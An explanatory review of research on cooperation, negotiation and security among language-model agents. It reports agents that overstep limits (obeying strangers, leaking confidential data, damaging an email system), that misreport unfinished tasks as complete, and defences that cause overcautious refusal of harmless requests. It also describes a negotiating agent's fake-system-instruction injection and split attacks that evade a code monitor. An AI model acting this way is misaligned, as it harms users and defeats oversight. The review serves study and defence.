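Some models become less generous when they reason more. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a one-shot public-goods game in groups of four. Each player either kept its money or put it in a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among the group, so each dollar given returned 50 cents to the giver. Making the model reason in five or six steps cut its cooperation rate by about 60%. Having it reflect on its decision and choose again cut the rate by 57.7%.

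*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a pot, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. When all seven were in one group, each contributed token returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor.

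Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members could pay a token to give another member a token or to take three away. In the other, they could do neither. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. The table counts an agent as a free rider whenever it contributed five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
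|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |

In the human experiment that the researchers based theirs on, people contributed 18.3 tokens. Free-riding did not benefit o1-mini's agents, which earned slightly less than they would have if none of them had ever contributed or sanctioned anyone.

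With more reasoning effort, o3-mini agents contributed more but earned less. Punishment probably explains the lower earnings, since each punishment destroys four tokens in total and the number of punishments per reward rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort. The agents also contributed unevenly at high effort. However, the high-effort figures come from a single run, while most of the others are averages of five.

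Affonso's results also count against the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference was half a percentage point. These comparisons keep the model the same, whereas o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B differ in much besides reasoning. GPT-4o's large drop came in a one-shot game, where a model that reasons carefully would correctly conclude that giving loses money. In a repeated game, it can just as well conclude that cooperating earns more.

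### Warm and dominant negotiators

Most of these studies test either how much an agent concedes or how well it cooperates. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that measured both at once. The 253 entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being assertive and pursuing one's own interest).

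Warm agents closed more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides can gain by trading concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made but created less joint value.

A warm agent can earn more on average than a cold one despite getting worse terms, if it closes more deals. In the purchase with a $20 surplus, a cold agent that gets $12 per deal but closes only 60% of its negotiations would average $7.20 per negotiation. A warm agent that gets $10 per deal and closes 80% would average $8. Which agent does better depends on how many deals the cold one loses.

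Dominance, by contrast, had no clear effect on how often an agent reached a deal, so an agent can combine it with warmth. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which covers the study's final version with over 180,000 negotiations, describes one such agent, Therapist 2.0. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It closed deals, claimed value for itself and left its counterparts satisfied. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to be ruthless and care only about winning. Its counterparts often walked away, so it claimed little value.

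The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working through its goals, its limits and what the other side might want. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value, the 93rd for claiming value and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. In this competition, better preparation could evidently improve both sides of the trade-off. But the agents all ran on the same small model and had no memory of earlier encounters. With memory, they would have more reason to punish a hard bargainer, and perhaps to take advantage of a soft one.

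### Talking agents into giving things away

Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value in the competition, tricked other agents into revealing the terms they would accept. It sent a message disguised as a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and saying the sender would not see the answer. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss then pressed for the terms they had revealed. It ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents for counterpart satisfaction, but that does not hurt an agent in a one-off negotiation.

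The victims mistook their partner's message for an instruction from someone they were supposed to obey. This is a different error from trusting a defector to reciprocate, and no rule for forgiving or punishing past moves protects an agent from it.

Agents make the same mistake with people. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which Shapira and colleagues deployed agents in a live laboratory environment, with lasting memories, email, chat and the ability to run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, some in good faith and some as adversaries. The agents followed unauthorized requests from strangers, handed over confidential information and consumed resources without limit. They also damaged the email system in a failed attempt to delete a secret, and in several cases reported unfinished tasks as complete. Shapira and colleagues conclude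 that the agents systematically misrepresented whom they served and what other people knew. Because some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, the study shows that such failures are possible, but not how often ordinary customers would cause them.

### Caution, greed or misreading?

On the selfish side, a low cooperation rate can have several causes. A cautious agent defects because it fears that its partner will. A greedy one expects its partner to cooperate and defects to get 5 points instead of 3. An agent can also misread the game, for example by treating the first of ten rounds as the only one. A developer needs to know which cause applies, because a guarantee against exploitation would reassure a cautious agent but give a greedy one no reason to cooperate.

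Small changes to the payoffs can help show whether an agent defects out of caution or greed. If defecting on a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 5, a greedy agent does best by cooperating with anyone who is likely to cooperate, so an agent that still defects either doubts its partner or misunderstands the game. If instead the 5 points stay and cooperating with a defector earns 2 points rather than 0, cooperating guarantees at least 2 points and defecting only 1. A cautious agent then cooperates, and an agent that defects is probably hoping for 5.

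GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated, so caution can't be the main explanation. Greed doesn't fit well either. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns less than half as much as cooperating until the last round, so a greedy agent that understood the game would at least test whether its partner reciprocates. GPT-5 Nano more likely treated every round as a separate game, or assumed that its partner would reason backward from the end and defect throughout. Gemini 3 Pro behaved much more like a greedy agent that understood the game. It cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which shows that a model with a higher cooperation rate can be the greedier one.

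In the public-goods experiment, o1-mini usually chose not to join the group that punishes free riders, which suggests that it was selfish rather than afraid of them. Its written reasons also suggest this, since it argued that free-riding would maximise its own gain. Across the experiment, agents whose cooperation declined cited equilibrium reasoning more often than cooperative agents did (by 32 percentage points), as well as free-riding (28 points) and a wish to avoid complexity (27 points). These reasons are only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its choice. The prompts also gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini may have assumed, as in a textbook exercise, that it should maximise its own tokens.

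Changing details that should not affect an agent's choices can reveal that it is misreading the game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10 and translated the prompt into five languages. Neither change affects which move is the best reply, yet the models cooperated least at the lowest stakes, although Mistral Large hardly reacted to the stakes. The language of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Part of any single cooperation rate therefore depends on how the game is presented, and measuring that part requires testing more than one wording.

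Huynh and colleagues also trained a program to infer from an agent's moves which of four strategies it was playing, including tit-for-tat and constant cooperation. Those two produce the same moves against a partner that never defects, so this kind of inference can distinguish them only if partners sometimes defect.

Another useful test is to ask an agent to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in Akata's experiments with the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, GPT-4 chose its own preferred concert in every round, even though it could correctly predict that its partner was taking turns. It coordinated much better when the researchers made it state a prediction before choosing, so at least some of its failure to take turns came from not using its predictions rather than from greed.

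Misreading can also make an agent look too soft. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone sent an agent to negotiate. The agent got the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone, $400 over budget. It may have compared the offer with the asking price instead of the buyer's limit. Training it to distrust sellers would not correct that error and might make it turn down a fair offer of $480.

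## Do defences against hostile partners cost cooperation with honest ones?

Defences that help an agent resist hostile messages may also make it refuse honest ones. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven language agents. One agent managed the project, and the others had jobs such as reviewing the literature and operating the laboratory robot. Soon after work began, the researchers sent one agent a hostile message urging a destructive experiment. Agents that were persuaded by the message often passed it on to other agents in their own words. A run counted as robust if no agent told the robot to carry out the experiment.

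The researchers tried four defences. Two were instructions in every agent's prompt. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of receiving an unrelated hostile message. With the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing, and with the active one, it also remembered warning its colleagues.

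To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from undefended runs, gave each a defence or none, and sent it six harmless but unusual requests. Doing this with six models and five conditions made 5,400 trials. The table shows how often the agents did as asked, with average robustness in the last row:

| | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
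|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.7% | 80.0% | 87.8% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 97.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 91.7% | 26.1% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Average acceptance | 87.1% | 52.3% | 60.7% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| Average robustness | 76.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 83.3% | 90.0% |

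(The acceptance averages differ slightly from the averages of the five rows, apparently because they include a sixth model that the paper's table omits.)

The instructions made agents much less cooperative, while the vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation. The comparison is clearest for the August version of GPT-4o. Passive instructions and the passive vaccine both stopped every attack on it, but acceptance fell to 26.1% with the instructions and stayed at 91.7% with the vaccine. This may be because a remembered example shows a model what a hostile message looks like, whereas a model told only to beware has to guess and can easily misjudge an unusual request. The vaccines did not work reliably for every model, though. GPT-4o mini's robustness was 50% with the passive vaccine, and only the active one improved it, to 86.1%. Each model's robustness figure comes from just 36 runs, so smaller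 differences could be due to chance.

The study is a limited guide to negotiation. All the models date from 2024, and the agents shared a goal, so none had a reason to bargain hard. Refusing odd requests is only a proxy for lost joint gains. An agent might refuse them and still do its job well, and in a mixed-motive game it may be right to refuse an odd request from a rival. Peigné and colleagues did not measure how much research the defended laboratories got done.

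### False alarms and missed attacks

A defence can treat an honest partner as hostile, which is a false alarm, or treat a hostile partner as honest, which is a missed attack. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents finding their way around New York, measures both errors by counting how often an agent disregards an honest agent's safe suggestion and how often it immediately follows a hostile agent's suggestion.

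In the laboratory, passive instructions raised refusals of harmless requests from about 13% to 48% and lowered successful attacks from about 23% to 13%. If 100 of 10,000 unusual messages were hostile, the instructions would prevent about 10 successful attacks and cause about 3,400 extra refusals, or roughly 330 refusals per attack prevented. This is only a rough guide, because the study counted attacks per group and refusals per agent. That many refusals may be acceptable to protect a laboratory, but not in the $20 purchase, where a refusal can cost the company as much as a bad deal.

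General suspicion makes an agent more likely to treat any partner as hostile, but no better at identifying the hostile ones. The agent therefore misses fewer attacks and raises more false alarms. A defence triggered by evidence can reduce one error without increasing the other as much, provided that the evidence distinguishes hostile partners from honest ones. For this reason, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) separately measures how much an agent checks its partners' work and whose work it checks.

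A chess experiment shows what general suspicion costs. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), four language agents discussed candidate moves and then voted on one. In some games an impostor argued for bad moves, and in some the agents had a warning that there might be one. The scores are in hundredths of a pawn, the unit in which chess programs rate positions:

| | No impostor | One impostor |
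|---|---|---|
| No warning | 198 | −116 |
| Warning | 46.5 | 72 |

The warning improved the score by 188 when there was an impostor and lowered it by about 152 when there wasn't. By these figures, it raises the expected score only if the chance of an impostor is above about 45%. When there was no impostor, agents accused honest colleagues and focused on trust instead of chess. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) similarly reports that groups without a saboteur agreed on a number more often when their prompts didn't mention saboteurs. But a single saboteur was enough to make agreement collapse, so ignoring the danger isn't a solution.

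Evidence from past behavior helps agents in negotiations. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several agents negotiated repeatedly, and one of them was an adversary. Among offers that would have left the voting agent better off than no deal, agents accepted 15% to 28% of the adversary's offers and 48% to 60% of the honest ones. They therefore rejected at least 40% of the honest offers that would have benefited them, although some of those rejections may have been ordinary haggling.

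Agents also distrusted honest partners. With one Gemini model and one method of scoring trust, only 27% to 30% of the votes on distrusted proposers concerned the adversary. Most of the rest concerned honest agents that bargained hard. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat made the same mistake when it classified behaviour based on a different idea of fairness as defection.

### Defences that wait for evidence

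Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested defences on GPT-5.4 agents fixing bugs together in shared software. In some runs, one agent secretly tried to insert a security flaw. A smaller model monitored every action, scored how suspicious it was, and blocked it if the score passed a threshold. Each defence also ran on the same tasks with no attacker present:

| Monitor's threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed with no attacker | Wrongful blocks in 50 honest tasks |
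|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 55.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 52.0% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 58.0% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 59.5% | 3 |

Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but let more attacks through, though even the most lenient monitor more than halved the attackers' success. The differences in bugs fixed are small enough to be due to chance. At the strictest setting, the monitor wrongly blocked something in 28% of honest tasks, but the agents tried another way and finished. A negotiating partner may be less willing to try again after being accused over an honest offer.

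Another defence had a second model summarise everything an agent read, to filter out hidden instructions. The summaries lost useful information, so the share of bugs the agent fixed fell by 9.2 percentage points even when there was no attacker. With the defence in place, 48% of attacks still succeeded. A defence that acts on every message can therefore reduce performance more, and protect less, than one that acts only on suspicious messages.

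How an agent should respond to an alarm depends on how common attackers are. Suppose one task in 100 includes an attacker and the strictest monitor detects every one of them. It would also raise an alarm in 28% of honest tasks, so more than 96% of tasks with an alarm would be honest. Blocking a single action or asking for proof is a sensible response to evidence this weak, but an agent that responded like grim trigger would mostly end cooperation with honest partners.

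When two agents split an attack between them, it succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor, because each agent's actions looked harmless on their own. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks, and an attacker that adapted to the monitor would probably have succeeded more often.

### Scoring security and usefulness together

An agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure, so a security score means little without a measure of how much useful work the agent does. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field. Researchers have since built several tests that measure more than one of these three.

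*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines security and task completion in one score. It tests agents that belong to several groups, such as a health forum and a workplace chat, and must not carry private information from one to another. The score is the share of tasks an agent completes without any security failure, so an agent that refused everything would score zero. In groups with fixed membership, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 92% of its tasks but only 59% securely. With Qwen 3.8 Max, the figures were 93% and 50%. However, an agent that leaks information and one that refuses too often can get the same score, although they need opposite corrections.

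*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) scores resistance to attacks and task completion separately. Its 124 tasks involve agents with different owners. In the bargaining tasks, for example, a buyer, a seller and an approver must close a valid sale. Each task has one honest version and four with an attack. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attacks best and also completed the most tasks in three of the six domains, so a better model can evidently improve on both measures. But comparing different models does not show what happens when a developer hardens one of them against attack, and Peigné and colleagues found the trade-off when they tested that.

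*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that agents can't defend against hostile partners without cooperating less with honest ones. It scored 13 models on how often they leaked their user's secrets and how often they wrongly refused, and none did well on both. Two methods of making models more loyal lowered one error rate only by raising the other.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, offer some evidence against this. They trained small models to answer a counterparty, such as a landlord asking about a tenant's budget. The counterparty, itself a language model, tried to infer the user's secrets from each answer. The reward was

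*U* − 0.5 × *L*

where *U* measures progress towards the user's goal and *L* is the share of secrets that the counterparty recovered, with the damaging ones counting for more. Both scores improved in all three models they trained, while their reproductions of the two earlier methods lowered *U*:

| Model and training | Progress towards the user's goal | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 58.1% | 37.0% |
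| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 62.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 52.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 59.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, earlier method using prompts | 36.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, earlier method using training | 38.7% | 29.2% |

On the test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, training reduced Qwen3-4B's wrongful refusals from 41.7% to 11.1% and its leaks from 12.0% to 10.2%. More than four fifths of the reduction in leaks remained when a different model played the counterparty. These results show that some hardened models can become more useful to their own users. They don't show whether the models remain good partners, because *U* doesn't count what the counterparty gains. They also don't refute the claim of a frontier, since a small model may start far enough from it to improve on both scores without reaching it.

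### When the worst partner teaches nothing

Huang and colleagues used a fixed counterparty with its own goal. A developer who wants stronger protection might instead train the agent against an adversary that learns to do as much damage as possible. This works well in zero-sum games, because the adversary can hurt the agent only by playing better, and the agent learns from each weakness the adversary finds.

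In other games an adversary may be able to hurt both sides. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use small payoff tables to show what goes wrong. This one has the payoffs of one of their games, with labels added for illustration (the agent's payoff comes first):

| | Partner delivers early | Partner delivers late | Partner wrecks the deal |
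|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prepares for early delivery | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Agent prepares for late delivery | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary that wants only to minimise the agent's payoff will always wreck the deal. The agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so its security level is −1 and every strategy has a worst-case loss of zero. Because no change in the agent's behaviour changes its score, training can't teach it anything, not even to prepare for a delivery.

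Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against its own interests in the game. It also happens in more complicated environments, such as Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. To discover different ways of cooking, one existing method trains pairs of agents to do well with each other and badly with members of other pairs. Instead, agents that met a stranger stood in front of the plates so that nobody could serve a meal.

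### An adversary with its own interests

The remedy is to require the adversary to play a strategy that is a best response to at least one strategy a partner could play. This partner need not resemble the agent that the adversary is attacking. Within that limit, the adversary still minimises the agent's payoff.

Wrecking the deal fails this test, because the partner always gets −1 from it and never less than 0 from delivering. Early delivery passes, since it is best for a partner who expects the agent to prepare for it, and so does late delivery. The agent's choices now have different worst cases. Preparing for early delivery guarantees 0 and preparing for late delivery guarantees 1. Preparing for early delivery a quarter of the time does better still:

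- If the partner delivers early, the agent averages ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5.
- If the partner delivers late, it averages ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5.

A learning program can't easily check whether a strategy is the best response to anything. Rational policy gradient, the method that Lauffer and colleagues propose, gets round this with an extra player called a manipulator. Training repeats three steps:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and learns only to increase its own reward.
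2. The manipulator looks ahead at what the adversary is about to learn, and changes its own play so that the adversary picks up habits that will hurt the agent. (This is a use of opponent shaping.)
3. The agent practises against the adversary and learns to do better.

The adversary never tries to harm anyone, so it has no reason to wreck a deal when doing so would leave it worse off. The manipulator's objective is to harm the agent, but it can do so only by teaching the adversary behaviour that benefits the adversary when the two play together. The developer discards the manipulator after training.

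In one Overcooked kitchen, rational policy gradient found a weakness in a pair of agents trained by self-play. An agent scored 240 with its usual partner but 4.6 with a partner the method found. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise, and the new partner went anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it, so the same sort of failure could happen with an honest stranger.

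Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether the method can make agents more robust. In a modified coin-collecting game, two players who couldn't see each other earned a reward if they presented coins of the same color. The researchers attacked the trained agents in two ways. One adversary minimised the agent's payoff. The other maximised the agent's regret, meaning here how much better another trained agent could do with the same partner. Both attackers had to be rational in the sense above:

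| How the agent was trained | Payoff under the first attack | Payoff under the regret attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversary that minimises payoff | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational adversary that maximises regret | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training produced an agent that could not play at all. The self-play agent looked nearly perfect under the first attack but almost collapsed under the second, so a developer who tested only one attacker could easily have missed the problem. The two agents trained with rational adversaries withstood both attacks.

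In one version of the method, adding manipulators made training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues also have not proved that the adversary always ends up rational. They trained small neural networks on games with clear rewards, and a language agent negotiating in English would be much harder to train this way.

### Exploitation that is still rational

Restricting adversaries to rational ones removes pointless sabotage, but it still allows partners that profit from hurting the agent. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only best response, so the restriction excludes every partner that might cooperate. An agent trained against the remaining adversaries learns to defect.

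Training fails differently in the game of Chicken. In the version that Lauffer and colleagues use, a player that yields to an insistent partner gets −1 while the partner gets 1, and both get −10 if neither yields. With or without the restriction, the adversary learned to insist and the agent learned always to yield. This protects the agent's security level, but any partner that discovers the habit can exploit it, including the bullies that LAFF was designed to deter.

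Cooperative partners can be rational when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, because cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat if the game is likely to continue. But constant defection is also rational, because it is the best response to a constant defector. An agent trained for the worst case will therefore still prefer constant defection to tit-for-tat, which loses slightly against a constant defector.

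Training against regret would at least penalise constant defection, which forgoes nearly 2 points per round in a long game against tit-for-tat. But tit-for-tat also forgoes 2 points per round against an unconditional cooperator. Such a partner is rational too, so a regret-maximising adversary could play that way and train the agent to exploit trusting partners.

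## Can reinforcement learning produce agents that are both cooperative and hard to exploit?

The training methods discussed so far change which opponents an agent practises against. A developer can also change what the agent learns to maximise. An agent that maximises its own payoff has a reason to exploit its partner, while one that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs has no reason to protect itself. Opponent shaping is a middle course in which the agent still maximises its own payoff, but its training takes into account that partners learn from how it treats them.

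*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained language agents on each of these targets, then tested them with cooperative partners, greedy partners and partners trained to exploit them. The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

### Three games

The agents played ten rounds of each game. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt labelled the moves A and B and did not name the game, so that a model could not simply draw on text about the dilemma from its training data.

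In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want, and if they ask for more than there are, they share the items in proportion to their demands. The players average 127.5 points each per round when every item goes to whoever values it more, and 82.5 when both always demand everything.

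Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, while the other player values each at 1 point. Each player sends one message and then demands a number of coins. Both hands and both demands become public before the next round, so a player can find out that its partner lied.

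If the coins always go to the player with the winning hand, the players average 50 points each. If both always demand all ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. That average is also the security level, because an agent that always demands ten coins gets at least five, and a partner can hold it to exactly five by doing the same.

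### Training on payoffs alone

Self-play had already worked well in negotiation games. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) trained language models on a filtered selection of games they played with copies of themselves. The game was Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a set of items, and the players' goals ranged from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold when the models played with people. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to people, but the self-play scores overstated it.

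When Piche and colleagues rewarded agents only for their own payoffs, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out fairly cooperative but became uncooperative during training. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even those their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins. A company that fine-tunes a cooperative model to maximize the company's profits could unintentionally turn it into a greedy negotiator.

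Training on summed payoffs had the opposite result. In Trust-and-Split, the agents learned to leave the coins to whoever valued them more, and averaged 49.9 of the possible 50 points. But they remained generous to greedy partners, which took most of the coins.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with LOLA, the method that Stastny and colleagues later used to study disagreements about fairness. An ordinary learner changes its strategy in whatever way would raise its payoff if its partner's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA agent instead maximises

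*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂)

where *V*₁ is its expected payoff, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and Δ*θ*₂ is the partner's predicted next learning step. This step depends on *θ*₁, because the partner learns from what the agent does. If the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. Reciprocity therefore pays even for a selfish agent.

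In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who had not programmed the strategy in.

LOLA has two drawbacks. It predicts its partner's learning step by assuming that the partner is an ordinary learner, so two LOLA agents mispredict each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. Piche and colleagues also point out that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models with billions of them.

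Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to influence the partner that takes less computation because it doesn't simulate the partner's learning. They assume that the partner tries to maximise its own payoff and is more likely to choose an action the more it expects to gain from it. The agent can therefore encourage helpful actions by rewarding the partner for earlier help, which raises the value of having helped. Duque and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's shaping term multiplies the same kinds of quantities as theirs.

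### The update, term by term

Reinforcement learning works with advantages. The advantage of a move is how much better the payoff from that round onwards turned out than expected. Let *A*ₜ be the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ the partner's advantage from the same round. After a batch of games, training makes each of the agent's moves more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative. The three training targets differ only in the weight:

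| Training target | Weight of the agent's move in round *t* |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | *A*ₜ |
| Summed payoff | *A*ₜ + *B*ₜ |
| Advantage Alignment | *A*ₜ + *βγ* × *B*ₜ × (*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …) |

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so older rounds count for less. The number *β* sets the strength of the shaping term, and at *β* = 0 the agent optimizes only its own payoff.

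An agent trained on summed payoffs always counts a benefit to its partner in a move's favour. With Advantage Alignment, whether it counts for or against the move depends on how the agent has fared:

| | Move helps the partner | Move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Game has gone well for the agent | More likely | Less likely |
| Game has gone badly for the agent | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose the partner cooperated in the last round, which left the agent 2 points better off than expected. The agent now cooperates, which costs it 1 point but leaves the partner 3 points better off. With *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, the weight is

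−1 + 0.45 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.43

so cooperating becomes more likely. If the partner had defected and left the agent 2 points worse off than expected, the weight of the same move would be −1 − 2.43 = −3.43, and cooperating would become less likely. The agent learns to reciprocate although nobody has told it what counts as defection.

If *β* is too small, the agents become greedy. If it is too large, they can inflate the shaping term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. This tuning is easy in a game with a known greedy payoff, but harder in a business negotiation without one.

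Duque and colleagues prove that the shaping term vanishes when both players are in equilibrium, so it does not disturb good agreements. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The shaping term can steer agents away from it during learning, but does not help them leave once they are there.

### The group baseline and the buffer of past agents

Calculating an advantage requires an estimate of the expected payoff. Reinforcement learning programs often train a second network to predict it, but this tends to be unstable with language models. Another option is to replay the game many times from every round and average the payoffs, but the number of replays grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

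Piche and colleagues instead run games in groups that share the same random events, such as the hands in Trust-and-Split. They take an agent's payoff from a given round onwards in one game and subtract the average payoff over the same rounds in the group's other games. If an agent earned a lot merely because it held winning hands, so did the agents in the other games, and the subtraction removes the effect of the hands.

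The agents train in self-play, with one model playing both sides. Half the time, the partner is an earlier version of the agent drawn from a buffer. Without some variety, both copies can learn to defect and never meet a partner that would reward cooperation. Storing the earlier versions takes little space because training changes only a small add-on to the model, about 0.1% of its size.

Piche and colleagues removed each component in turn and measured average payoffs in self-play:

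| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the shaping term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The shaping term was the only component that mattered in every game. Without the buffer, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm but did just as well in Trust-and-Split. The group baseline was essential in Trust-and-Split, where payoffs depend heavily on luck and on what the agents happen to say, but it made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random events. These results come from three training runs per variant, so the smaller differences mean little.

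### How much of the trade-off remains

The main experiment trained eight agents on each target, from different random seeds, and paired them with copies of themselves and with greedy agents, meaning those trained on their own payoffs. These are the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Training target | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
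| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

On a plot of self-play payoff and payoff against a greedy agent, Advantage Alignment lies well above the straight line between the other two targets. At a self-play payoff of 41.6, the line predicts 21.2 against a greedy agent, but Advantage Alignment agents earned 5 points more. Switching the target from own payoff to summed payoff gains 22.4 points in self-play and loses 10 points against a greedy agent. Advantage Alignment achieves 63% of that gain with 13% of the loss.

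The summed-payoff agents did surprisingly badly against greedy partners. If they had demanded all ten coins whenever they held the winning hand, they would have averaged at least 25. They earned 17.5, so they must have given away coins that they valued more than their partners did.

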